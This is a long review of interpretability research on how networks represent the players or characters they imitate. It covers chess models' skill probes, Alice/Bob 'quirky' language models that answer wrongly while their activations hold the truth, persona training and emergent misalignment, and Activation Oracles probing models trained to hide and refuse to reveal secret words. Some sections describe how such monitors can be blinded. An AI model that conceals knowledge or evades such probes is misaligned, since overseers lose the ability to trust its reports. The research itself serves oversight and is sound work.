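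| Network and start | No steering | Towards high skill | Towards low skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 16 layers, 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 8 layers, 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

(The win rates count a draw as half a win.)

The gains matter more than the losses because simply damaging the network could also cause losses. The 16-layer network's rise from 16.7% to 43.2% recovers half of the drop caused by starting the game with random moves. With a vector taken from the probe's weights, the network reached 42.2%, so the direction the probe uses to read skill also affects play.

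Steering may help so much more after random moves because the network could play better all along, and the vector cancels misleading evidence that the players are weak. A predictor that infers who is playing should treat 20 random moves as the work of very weak players, and should then predict weak moves. Karvonen checked this on 4,000 such games, and the probe classified 99.4% of them as low skill. A normal game has no such evidence to cancel. Karvonen adds that the average rating in the training data, 1690, is already above the network's own strength, so raising the estimate of the players' skill can't help much.

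The explanation fits the theory well, but the vector may represent more than skill. Strong players' games also contain more orderly positions than weak players' games, and random moves produce disorderly ones. Adding the vector could work partly by making the model treat the position as more ordinary. An experiment could separate the two effects by having strong players take over after the 20 random moves. If the probe measures skill, its output should rise with each good move, even while the position is still disorderly.

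### When the rating is an input

Karvonen's networks have to infer skill. Maia-2, the model that Tang and colleagues built to predict human moves, gets it as an input. Its predecessor, Maia, was a set of nine separate networks, each trained on players in one rating band. Maia-2 is a single network that receives the current position and the ratings of both players, sorted into 11 categories. Each category has a learned vector, and the network adds a transformed version of the two players' vectors $e_a$ and $e_o$ to the queries, the part of attention that determines what to look for:

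$$Q^* = Q + (e_a \oplus e_o)\,W^*.$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means appending one vector to the other. Changing the player's own rating changes the predicted move in up to 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's rating changes it in up to 6%.

Maia-2 receives the players' ratings as input but not the earlier moves, so it can infer little about a player's strength on its own. A probe that found the rating in its activations would only be recovering an input, like a probe for return-to-go in a Decision Transformer. An experimenter can still use Maia-2 to study what changes inside the network when it imitates a weaker player, by lowering the rating while holding the position and weights fixed.

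A network that imitates a novice might fail to detect that its queen is under attack, or it might detect the attack and predict the novice's blunder anyway. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating setting, switches to the best move at some higher setting, and never switches back. They counted a move as a blunder if it lowered the probability of winning by more than 10 percentage points.

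Jiao and colleagues trained linear probes for 172 chess concepts, such as whether a knight attacks two valuable pieces at once (a fork), or whether a piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders. The rules of chess determine each label, and guessing would be right half the time. The probes averaged about 96% accuracy after each of the network's two transformer blocks. Accuracy barely changed across the 11 rating settings, with a typical standard deviation of 0.57 percentage points. Probes trained at the highest setting still scored about 93% at the lowest, so the network also represents the concepts in nearly the same directions at both settings.

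This stability is less surprising given how Maia-2 works. The network encodes the board before the rating has any influence, and the residual stream carries that encoding forward, so the concepts would remain readable unless later layers overwrote them. The 172 concepts are also all facts about the current position. Tang and colleagues had earlier run a few probes, including one for Stockfish's overall judgement of who stands better. That judgement was less readable after the blocks that use the rating than before them, especially at low rating settings, but simple facts such as whether a player can capture the queen were unaffected. Imitating a novice may therefore degrade the network's assessment of the position while leaving the facts intact. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test plans of several moves or long-term judgements.

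### Recovering the better move

If the information is still there, the network should be able to use it to choose better moves. Jiao and colleagues froze the whole network except its output layer, the linear map from the final activations to move scores, which holds 8.2% of the parameters. They retrained a separate copy of this layer for each of 71 concepts, always with the best move as the target. In the lowest band, below 1200, retraining raised the share of test positions in which the network predicted the best move from 14.4% to 82.8%. At settings where the original network had failed, blunders fell from 52.5% of moves to 8.0%.

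Layers trained only on activations from the highest setting still reached 80.0% in the lowest band, which suggests that the new layers had not simply learned to correct low-rated activations.

Jiao and colleagues also tried an intervention that leaves the weights unchanged. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations as combinations of a few features drawn from a large set. They then amplified the features most associated with the concept that mattered in each position. This raised best-move accuracy in the lowest band to 42.7%, while amplifying random features gave 16.3%. Probe accuracy for the concepts changed by less than one percentage point.

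The skill a network is imitating must therefore be read separately from the knowledge available inside it. Karvonen's probe estimates the skill, and the concept probes measure part of the knowledge. A network set to imitate a 1000-rated player can predict that the player will leave the queen hanging even though the network's own activations represent the threat. Language models can likewise answer wrongly in character while their activations represent the right answer. A low skill estimate is therefore not evidence that the network couldn't do better.

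The jump to 82.8% is weaker evidence than it seems, because the output layer was retrained on the right answers. It shows that a linear map can find the better move from these activations, but not that the original network uses the information in this way. The choice of positions also made the right move much easier to guess. For the concept "the opponent's piece on e5 has more attackers than defenders", for example, Jiao and colleagues kept only positions in which the concept holds, the best move acts on it, and the move predicted at a low rating is a blunder that fails to act on it. Capturing on e5 is usually good in such positions, so a layer could learn to favour that capture without taking anything else into account.

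This would also explain why, at all but the lowest settings, a layer trained on one concept did worse than the original network on positions selected for other concepts. Jiao and colleagues take this result as a sign that each layer restores the use of one concept. A harder test would use positions where the piece on e5 looks weak but taking it is a mistake. The amplified features have the same problem, because the experimenters chose them knowing which concept mattered.

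The result also does not locate the mechanism that makes Maia-2 play at different levels. Jiao and colleagues point out that the rating enters in the attention blocks and that the original output layer is the same for every rating.

In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) looked for the mechanism in Maia-3, the successor to Maia-2. The largest version of Maia-3 predicts the human move 57.1% of the time, which *Chessformer* (2026) reports as the best result so far. Litman used a smaller version with eight layers and 16 attention heads per layer, removed the heads one at a time, and measured how much each removal changed the score of a given move. Litman then averaged the heads' layer numbers, weighting each head by the size of its effect.

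As the rating input rose from 700 to 2500, this average moved deeper for every kind of move Litman tested. It moved by 0.88 layers for knight forks of king and queen, and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for forks by other pieces. One head in an early layer contributed about the same amount at every rating. The contributions of two later heads grew four- to eightfold on knight forks, reaching 30% of the total effect. At least one of these two heads appears to follow the geometry of knight moves. Greater confidence in good moves doesn't fully explain the shift, because blunders that became less probable at higher ratings also shifted deeper.

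This is consistent with the early layers processing the position in the same way at all ratings and the later layers processing it further at high ratings. It also complicates steering, since the best layer for changing a move may differ between ratings.

### Playing better than everyone in the data

Even a correct reading of the imitated skill would not reveal the network's playing strength. Sampling at a low temperature acts like a majority vote among the players in the training data, and can make the network play better than any of them. Zhang and colleagues call this transcendence.

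Suppose two players face a position with one good move and two possible blunders. Each player finds the good move with probability 0.4 and makes their own favourite blunder, different from the other player's, with probability 0.6. A model that blends the two players equally gives the good move probability 0.4 and each blunder 0.3. If the model always plays its most probable move, it always plays the good move here, even though both players usually blunder.

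In the network that Zhang and colleagues trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The estimated chance of winning rose by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position. Most of this improvement came from large gains in a few positions, as one would expect if lowering the temperature mainly removes blunders.

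Temperature changes the output probabilities after the last layer, so the network's activations in a given position are the same at every temperature. A skill probe would therefore give the same reading whether the network is sampled at a temperature where it blunders often or at one where it outplays every player it learned from. The reading describes the players whose moves the network predicts, not how well the network plays under a particular sampling rule.

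A network can estimate a player's skill, as Karvonen found, and still average over many players. It can infer that a player is rated about 1000 and then average over everyone at that level, all of whom blunder in different ways. Averaging cancels errors only if they differ between players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their network trained on players rated up to 1500 failed to surpass them because stronger players' choices are less varied. They did find less variety in that dataset's moves, though they could measure it only in positions that recur often, mostly openings and endgames. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this cancelling of individual errors skill denoising and distinguish it from two other routes to transcendence, skill selection and skill generalization.

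### Individual players

All these results come from two small families of models trained on Lichess games. Karvonen's two networks differ only in depth, and Zhang and colleagues built theirs on Karvonen's code. Maia-2 and Maia-3 come from the same line of research and take the rating as an input. Nobody has shown that the skill direction in one of these networks has a counterpart in a predictor of a different design.

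Even less is known about reading a player's identity from a model's activations. Players' games do contain enough information to identify many of them. *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trained a network specifically to recognise players, and gave it 100 games by an unknown player and 100 by each of 2,844 candidates. It identified the right player 86% of the time without the opening moves and 98% with them. Accuracy was still 92.6% among players all rated around 1900, so skill was not the main cue. For top players from two websites, accuracy fell to 31% among 2,157 candidates.

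A next-move predictor is less suited to identifying players than a network built for that purpose. It is usually given one game rather than 100, and its training rewards recognising a player only to the extent that this improves its predictions. Earlier work had identified players by fine-tuning a separate move predictor for each candidate and checking which one best predicted the unidentified player's games. Among 400 candidates, that method was right 55% of the time, compared with 95% for the purpose-built network.

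Developers who want a model to imitate a particular person therefore usually give it that person's identity. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) introduced Maia4All, which models individual players from small numbers of games. According to *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026), Maia4All replaces Maia-2's rating-category vector with a vector for a particular player. Finding the player's identity in such a model's activations would be no more informative than finding the rating in Maia-2's.

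Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Masters*, come closest to studying individual players through activations. They made ten copies of Karvonen's 16-layer network and trained each further on one grandmaster's games. On new games, the copies predicted their own grandmaster's moves 48.3% of the time on average, compared with 46.3% for the original network and 46.6% for the copies trained on other grandmasters. They then ran pairs of copies on the same positions and measured the distance between their activations. This distance was larger in games by either copy's grandmaster than in games by others, most clearly in layers 10 to 14.

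Each copy has evidently learned something particular to its player, but the experimenters decided in advance which copy would imitate whom. The result therefore can't show whether one network trained on all ten players' games would distinguish between them. Kang and Narasimhan's Lichess scores don't settle this either, because they come from latent variables built for the purpose and differ between two reports of the same test.

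Style, which lies between skill and identity, lacks even reliable labels. When Frisoni and colleagues asked expert players to assign each of the ten grandmasters a dominant style, such as attacking or positional, the answers largely agreed for only four. Players' names are easier to obtain as labels, so one could train a probe on Karvonen's unmodified network to tell apart a few hundred players of similar rating, excluding the opening moves, and compare its score with that of a classifier given the same moves.

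## Language models fine-tuned to answer as named characters

Nobody knows exactly what a real chess player would do in a new position, even when the player's name and rating are known. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing characters to serve as demonstrators, writing answers for each one, and fine-tuning a language model on those answers (continuing its training on a small, specialised dataset). They then know which character should be active for any prompt and what that character would say.

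Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) set up the test that later studies build on in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. Their models answer correctly if the prompt contains the name Alice and make systematic errors if it contains the name Bob. They wanted to know whether a probe can recover the right answer from a model that is giving a wrong one, a problem researchers call eliciting latent knowledge. The experiment also shows what changes inside a model when it switches between two demonstrators.

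Mallen and colleagues built 12 datasets of questions with two possible answers, and gave a character named Bob a faulty rule for answering each kind of question. In addition problems, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one higher than the true sum's and the rest matches, so he counts 25 + 31 = 66 as true and 25 + 31 = 56 as false. Asked whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, Bob says yes if it lies east of Greenwich. If Bob always gave the opposite of the correct answer, any representation of his answer would also represent the truth, and no probe could tell the two apart. The researchers fine-tuned eight open models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each dataset separately, which gave 96 models.

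### Three ways to represent two characters

Mallen and colleagues started with three hypotheses. If knowledge is *context-dependent*, the activations represent a character's answers only when that character is in the prompt. The same direction might then represent "the character in this prompt would say yes" for every character. If knowledge is *context-independent*, the activations represent both characters' answers whichever name appears. According to the *chameleon* hypothesis, the activations always represent the truth, or the answers of some typical character, and the model adjusts its output to suit the character in the prompt.

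Linear probes were trained on activations from Alice prompts to predict Alice's answers. In these prompts the correct answer is also the one the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to read either. The probes were then applied to Bob prompts, where the two differ. There, a probe should stay correct if it reads the truth, but switch to Bob's errors if it reads the coming output.

They scored each probe by how much of a gap it closed:

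$$\frac{\mathrm{AUROC} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}.$$

The ceiling comes from a probe trained on the correct answers in Alice prompts, and the floor from a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob prompts. The best method appends each of the two possible answers to the prompt in turn and fits a logistic regression to both sets of activations. It closed 89% of the gap between floor and ceiling, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.85, given an average floor of 0.53 and ceiling of 0.89. An ordinary logistic regression fitted to activations at the end of the prompt closed 81%.

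A harder version of the test simulates a situation in which people can check only easy answers. Mallen and colleagues trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method still closed 75% of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79.

The remaining shortfall comes mostly from the probes rather than from missing information. A probe trained directly on the correct answers in Bob prompts scored 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 for Alice prompts. The truth therefore stays linearly readable while the model answers as Bob, much as chess concepts stay readable in Maia-2 when it imitates a novice.

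Mallen and colleagues also trained probes on Bob's answers in Bob prompts and tested them on Alice prompts. These probes didn't follow the model's output either. Together, the two results favour context-independent knowledge. If the chameleon hypothesis were true, Bob's answers should be hard to find when only Alice is in the prompt. But Bob's rules use simple properties of the question, such as a city's longitude, and a model might represent those even if it had never been trained on Bob. Comparing the same models before and after fine-tuning would show how much the planted characters contribute.

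### Choosing a layer without looking at Bob

Early layers held little information about the answer. Probes on middle layers still predicted the true answer on Bob prompts, but probes on later layers sometimes predicted Bob's answer instead. An experimenter who picked the layer with the best score on Alice prompts could easily end up with a probe that predicts the model's output rather than the truth.

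Picking the layer that works best on Bob prompts would defeat the purpose, because in practice nobody would know the correct answers there. Mallen and colleagues therefore use the *earliest informative layer*. This is the first layer $\ell$ whose score on Alice prompts satisfies

$$\mathrm{AUROC}(\ell) - 0.5 \;\ge\; 0.95\,(\mathrm{AUROC}_{\max} - 0.5).$$

If the best layer scores 0.90, the rule picks the first layer that scores at least 0.88. This slightly lowers accuracy on Alice prompts but improves the chance of reading the truth in Bob prompts. The 89% and 75% figures both use this rule.

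Mallen and colleagues also tried two methods that find a direction without labels, by looking for consistent differences between a statement and its negation. These methods rarely switched to Bob's answers, but they closed only 54% of the gap in the harder test. They did much worse, at 15% and 36%, when fitted on all the data, including Bob's prompts.

The evidence that the models *use* these directions is weaker. Mallen and colleagues mirrored the activations across a probe's boundary between "true" and "false" and checked how the model's answers in Bob prompts changed. Directions computed as a difference between average activations affected the answers much more than directions from logistic regression. The effects were relatively small in the middle layers, where the probes transferred best. Mallen and colleagues leave open whether changing the representation of Alice's answer would change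 what the model says as Bob. Checking this would directly test the chameleon hypothesis.

### Reading the character instead of the truth

All the probe scores so far measure how well a probe recovers the correct answer. A perfect truth probe gives the same result for Alice and Bob, so it can't show which character the model is answering as. Mallen and colleagues built a separate anomaly detector that distinguishes the two.

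The detector starts from a truth probe at every layer. For each question, it collects the scores from all layers into one vector $x$. They fitted a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ to the vectors from Alice's easy questions, and measured how unusual a new vector is by its Mahalanobis distance:

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu)}.$$

This distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of 0.95 for the best probes, though the detector was fitted without any Bob prompts. This is likely because in Bob prompts the middle layers can point to one answer and the late layers to the other, which would be rare in Alice prompts.

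A program that searched the prompt for the word "Bob" would score 1.0, so the detector doesn't recover anything hidden. Unlike that program, though, the detector doesn't require anyone to know in advance what to search for. It also seems to respond to more than the name. It was nearly perfect on most datasets, but scored between 0.69 and 0.90 on the three where the fine-tuned models behaved much the same as Alice and as Bob. A detector of the name alone should have done equally well on those. However, the detector measures only distance from Alice, so it couldn't distinguish Bob from a third character.

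Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, repeated the experiment with Mamba, a recurrent network. They fine-tuned it on eleven of the tasks and compared it with a transformer of similar size. In Mamba, probes trained on Alice's easy questions reached an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.78 on Bob's hard ones, depending on the method, while the model's own answers to them averaged 0.59. Probes in the transformer scored 0.66 to 0.75. (The summary table lists one of the transformer probes at 0.52, but its scores on individual tasks average 0.71.) The anomaly detector did slightly worse in Mamba, at 0.76 to 0.82, than in the transformer, at 0.81 to 0.85. The separation between truth and output therefore also occurs without attention, although Paulo and colleagues read Mamba's residual stream and not its recurrent state.

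### Does a model that plays Darwin believe in the aether?

Keeping track of the truth helped the Alice and Bob models with half of their task, which was to answer correctly as Alice. A model that only ever plays one mistaken character doesn't get that benefit. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested such models, using 10 historical figures and 5 general types from past eras as the characters.

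For each persona, the researchers wrote false statements that the person would have believed and false statements that the person would have rejected. For example, Darwin would have agreed that a luminiferous aether carries light, but not that the Sun orbits the Earth. Since both claims are false, a probe for truth should give them similar scores, and any difference after training reflects the persona.

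Sturgeon and colleagues compared several ways of creating a persona. The simplest training used 300 questions answered in character. Open Character Training first teaches the model to prefer answers that fit a written description of the character's outlook, then trains it on the character's reflections about itself. For comparison, the researchers studied emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model harmful more generally.

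They trained truth probes on general statements and scaled each model's scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They then measured how far training had raised the scores of the relevant falsehoods. In two behavioural tests, they started a conversation in which the model had already asserted a falsehood. They either challenged it ("Are you sure? Many experts disagree.") or asked a question whose answer depended on it. These are the results for the larger model, Llama 3.3 70B:

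| Training | Rise in truth score | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

In the smaller model, Qwen 3 8B, the truth scores rose by 0.04, 0.09 and 0.15.

The models trained on in-character answers had clearly adopted their personas, giving the right identity in 98% of replies to questions such as where they were born. But they usually withdrew the persona's false beliefs under mild pressure, often without leaving the role. In an example from Sturgeon and colleagues, the Darwin model responds to a challenge about the aether with "I confess I am no physicist". The model is still fully in character here, so a low truth score for the aether is not evidence that it has stopped playing Darwin.

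Open Character Training changed Llama more than training on answers in character did. The resulting models denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original Llama. Their truth directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.40 with the original direction, compared with 0.82 after training on answers in character. A probe fitted before Open Character Training could therefore misread the trained model. The same risk arises when a probe fitted on one prompted persona is used on another.

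Several details make the exact numbers less certain. The misalignment row concerns different claims, such as ones about historical atrocities, so it isn't directly comparable with the other rows. The paper also reports the 0.12 figure for Open Character Training as a layer-30 value for how much more the believed falsehoods rose than the rejected ones. At layer 56, where Sturgeon and colleagues read the misaligned models, that difference was 0.20. For training on answers in character it was −0.03, which is no shift towards the persona. Layer 30 is a questionable place to read Llama because the original model's truth probe did no better than chance there on text in chat format.

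The probes may also track likelihood or coherence rather than truth, as Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge. In Llama, the believed falsehoods scored 0.43 after training on answers in character, only 0.05 higher than before, so they must have started at about 0.38, far above ordinary falsehoods. Claims that educated people once accepted sound more plausible than random false ones. The scores were still somewhat related to behaviour, since the chance that a persona model would defend a statement rose from about 7% to 27% as the statement's score rose from one standard deviation below average to one above.

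Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a probe to separate the falsehoods a persona would have believed from those it would have rejected. Its direction was almost orthogonal to the truth direction (cosine −0.003), so what Darwin would say can be read separately from what is true. But the probe classifies statements, so it doesn't detect whether the model is currently playing Darwin.

### Training that selects a character

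Researchers can also train a model to answer as several characters when nothing in the prompt indicates which one should answer. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) did this with another pair of characters named Alice and Bob. Each question carries the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Alice answers correctly on A and refuses on B, and Bob does the reverse. Every reply begins with the character's name. After fine-tuning on equal numbers of both characters' replies, the small model Gemma 3 1B gave each name a probability of about one half.

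The model was then trained by reinforcement learning on A questions, with correct answers rewarded regardless of the name. The probability of "Alice" rose to nearly 1. Accuracy on A questions rose from 40% to 63%, and accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero, though the questions themselves were identical. Training on B questions had the opposite effect.

To explain this, Barzdukas and colleagues treat the model as a blend of fixed policies, where policy $i$ has weight $w_i = e^{\eta_i} / \sum_j e^{\eta_j}$ and earns an average reward $r_i$. If training adjusts only the weights, then following the gradient of the average reward $\bar r$ gives

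$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar r).$$

Policies that earn more than the current average gain weight, and the others lose it. Unless all policies earn the same, the weight of every policy that earns less than the maximum provably goes to zero. Bob earns nothing on A questions, so Bob's weight goes to zero and the model loses the ability to answer B questions.

The same thing happened with twenty characters, each of whom answered questions from a different set of three out of six groups. Training the model on groups A, D and F led it to imitate the one character who answered all three. In another version, the characters had no names and reasoned in different languages. Training on B questions led the model to imitate the character who reasoned in Chinese, and the share of Chinese reasoning on A questions rose from 40% to 95%.

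The measurements that the paper calls "probes" are the probabilities the model assigns to particular tokens, such as the character's name, when the experimenters supply the rest of the reply. After reinforcement learning, the experimenters identified the character by searching the output for its name. They did not read any activations. The experiment shows that a model can behave like a blend of demonstrators and that training can shift the proportions, but it does not show how the network represents those proportions.

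The design would also be poor for testing a probe. At the end of the prompt, the fine-tuned model gives the two names roughly equal odds and then samples one at random, so no probe on the earlier activations could predict the name better than those odds allow. After that, the name is in the text, and a probe could read it from there.

### Few characters, named in the prompt

Mallen and colleagues' design has a related weakness. A name in the prompt identifies the active character, so the model never has to infer who is speaking from what they have said. The chess networks got no names or ratings, so they had to infer a player's skill from the moves. Experimenters could make the Alice and Bob test more like chess by leaving out the names and starting each prompt with a few answers from one of the characters. A single sum with its first digit one too high would then be evidence for Bob, while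 sums that Alice and Bob judge alike would provide no evidence. They could compare a probe's reading after each answer with the correct odds, which can be calculated.

The characters are also few and narrow. Each of the 96 models has only two, and Bob is defined by one rule for one kind of question. A model trained on human text has had far more demonstrators, each with opinions on many subjects. Mallen and colleagues doubt that context-independent knowledge covers so many characters, because the residual stream has limited capacity. They consider it implausible that a model represents, in most contexts, what Jennifer Aniston knows. They propose measuring this "persona capacity" by adding more and more characters. Barzdukas and colleagues' twenty-character model could be a starting point if someone read its activations.

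Fine-tuning can also make a character easier to find. The planted characters don't share space with large amounts of other knowledge, and Mallen and colleagues suspect that the training overwrote some of the model's natural mechanisms. Their probes' success with Alice and Bob is therefore weak evidence about characters that a model learned from ordinary text.

### Asking about activations in words

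A linear probe needs a labelled set of examples for each property. An Activation Oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations and a question in ordinary language, and writes an answer. One could ask it directly which character the other model is playing. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles for four models in *Activation Oracles*.

The oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by the question. After the oracle's second layer, they take its own activation $h$ at each placeholder and add an activation $v$ from the other model, rescaled to the same length:

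$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

The oracles' training set contains about a million examples. Some are questions about hidden instructions that gave the model a personality, such as a pirate's, so the oracle learns to describe a character from activations. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. In the rest, the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the ones the activations belong to.

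An oracle may succeed by reconstructing the prompt from the activations and answering from those words, without reading anything else about the model's internal state. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) calls this text inversion and describes it as a major obstacle to evaluating oracles. Word-count baselines address the same problem for linear probes.

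PersonaQA is a test that guards against text inversion. Karvonen and colleagues invented 100 people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game, and fine-tuned models on 500 short texts about each person. They then prompted these models with only "My name is" and a name, and asked the oracle questions such as what the person's favourite food was. The oracle had trained on the original model, so it had never encountered these facts, and the prompt didn't contain them either.

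Oracles for the open models answered about 14% of the questions correctly, compared with about 5% for a model without oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The low scores are hard to interpret. On a similar dataset, linear probes reached only 25%. The fine-tuned models themselves answered over 80% of open questions correctly but did little better than guessing when Karvonen and colleagues rephrased them as yes-or-no questions, so the facts may not be firmly represented. A model might also retrieve a person's favourite food only when asked about food, and the prompt contained no such question. PersonaQA tests whether an oracle can read facts about a named character. The name is in the prompt, so the test doesn't measure whether an oracle can identify the character.

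Oracles also give an answer whether or not the activations support one. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, looked for a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. They used models that hint at a secret word but never say it, and did not use PersonaQA because it gives too few correct answers. Four oracles named the secret word in 17% to 65% of cases. The oracles' ratings of their own confidence, from 0 to 100, did not help to identify the right answers, and one oracle gave higher ratings on average when it was wrong. The best approach was to list the 20 possible words and compare the probabilities that the oracle assigned to them, which more than doubled the accuracy of one oracle. An experimenter who has planted the characters always has a list of the possible answers.

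Without a list, one can ask the same question repeatedly and keep only consistent answers. When Bauer and colleagues required at least eight of ten attempts to agree, an oracle's accuracy on secret words rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases still had an answer. They also improved the training, mainly with better practice questions, which raised the benchmark score from 0.244 to 0.435 on a scale where guessing gives zero. The improved oracles still make things up frequently, though some apparent failures come from the scoring. On one yes-or-no task, an oracle was right only half the time because it nearly always answered "No", but its probabilities for "Yes" and "No" separated the cases with an AUROC of 0.83.

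Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) reported in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* that training an oracle on the model it will examine can make it less accurate. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words and trained an oracle on each copy. When the copies gave helpful hints and had trained only on the word game, an oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a copy with a different hidden word named it 71% of the time, and oracles trained on the copy being examined named it only 35% of the time. Every oracle did worse on copies that had also learned to refuse direct requests for the word, and the differences between oracles were smaller.

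The blind spot is in the oracle, not the model under study. When one model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on a "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. A linear probe could still read the missing word from the oracle's own activations. When Bersia and Gaintseva undid the training changes to the oracle's layers 18 to 23, the oracle again gave the word a higher probability. One possible explanation is that the hidden word leaves a trace in every activation the oracle trains on, whatever the question, so the oracle learns to ignore it. A character that a model plays all the time could leave a similar constant trace. If so, an oracle trained on that model might be the worst one for identifying the character, but Bersia and Gaintseva tested only words.

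## Language models prompted to write as real people or character types

A model trained on ordinary text has learned from a huge number of authors, and an experimenter can prompt it to write as one of them. Prompting allows far more characters than fine-tuning does, but usually nobody knows how the real person would have answered. Politicians are a useful exception because their votes measure their politics independently of what the model writes.

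### Reading the politics of legislators

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, prompted three open chat models with about 7 billion parameters to write as members of the US Congress. Each prompt asked for a statement by a named politician and started the reply with "In 2019, [name] said that". The researchers recorded the activations of the attention heads at this point, before the model had written any of the statement. Attention heads are the parallel units that make up the attention part of each layer, with 32 per layer in these models. The researchers trained a separate linear probe on each of the 1,024 heads.

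Kim and colleagues trained the probes to predict each politician's DW-NOMINATE score, which political scientists compute from voting records and which runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The data covered everyone who served in the 116th Congress plus the president, 552 people in all. They fitted the probes on half of these people, tested on the other half, and then swapped the halves. They measured success by the Spearman correlation, which compares the predicted order of the politicians with the true order and is 1 when the two match exactly.

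| Spearman correlation | Llama 2 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single head | 0.854 | 0.846 | 0.861 |
| Average of the 32 best heads | 0.870 | 0.864 | 0.885 |
| Best single head, shuffled scores | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.156 |
| News outlets, same 32 heads | 0.798 | 0.764 | 0.720 |
| Steering strength and slant of essays | 0.607 | 0.396 | 0.381 |

The correlations with shuffled scores are above zero because each is the highest from 1,024 probes. With this many politicians, the highest correlation from that many probes should be about 0.14 by chance alone. Non-linear probes did no better overall than linear ones.

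The high correlations say less about individuals than they seem to, because a probe can do well by detecting only the party. Suppose the parties are equally large and every Democrat's score is to the left of every Republican's. If a probe separates the parties perfectly and its average correlation within a party is $\rho_w$, its correlation over the whole Congress is

$$\rho = 0.75 + 0.25\,\rho_w.$$

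A probe that ordered the members of each party at random would therefore still score 0.75. On these assumptions, the correlation within each party is about 0.4 for the best single heads and about 0.5 for the averages of 32 heads. The probes seem to recover differences between members of the same party, but much less accurately than the headline figures suggest. Even a probe with a perfect score could not identify an individual, since many legislators vote alike.

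Kim and colleagues point out that the models may also have memorised the scores, which are public. To test this, they applied the same probes, without retraining, to prompts that asked for a statement from one of 400 news outlets. Ad Fontes Media had rated these outlets from left to right, using panels of one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning analyst. The probes' predictions correlated with these ratings at 0.72 to 0.80, which memorised voting scores can't explain, because news outlets have no voting records. The probes had evidently found a more general left–right direction, although it worked less well for political parties outside the United States.

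The probes also responded to text that came with no politician's name. When Mistral wrote an essay about immigration, a probe gave liberal readings on the words about the benefits of immigrants and conservative readings on the words about the problems they might cause. Kim and colleagues present this as a way to monitor the perspective that a model has adopted. But the probe seems to measure which viewpoint the current words express, whether or not the writer shares it. The essay was a balanced summary of both sides by a single author, so a probe that measured who was writing should have given about the same reading throughout.

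### Steering political opinions

To test whether the models use this direction, Kim and colleagues added it to the most predictive heads while the models wrote about nine issues, such as abortion and gun control. They generated 1,134 essays and had GPT-4o rate their political slant. On a sample of 21 essays, its ratings agreed closely with the average of ten human raters. The essays moved in the intended direction in all three models, though less reliably in Mistral and Vicuna. Steering worked towards both liberal and conservative positions, so damage to the network alone can't explain the effect. Stronger edits did cause damage, making more than half of the texts incoherent.

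In one test, Kim and colleagues gave Llama 2 a neutral list of facts about a nuclear energy law passed after the model was trained. The model supported the law whether they steered it to the left or to the right. It praised the law for reducing greenhouse gases when steered left, and stressed independence from Russian and Chinese fuel when steered right. The direction therefore affects the reasons a model gives as well as its conclusions.

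The layer that gives the best predictions is not always one where edits change the model's output. In Llama 2, a head in layer 26 predicted the legislators' scores with a correlation of 0.84. But edits to the last 11 of the 32 layers, which include layer 26, had no effect on the essays (a correlation of −0.02), while edits to the first 21 layers did (0.54). Kobayashi and colleagues saw the same pattern with subgoals in the grid world.

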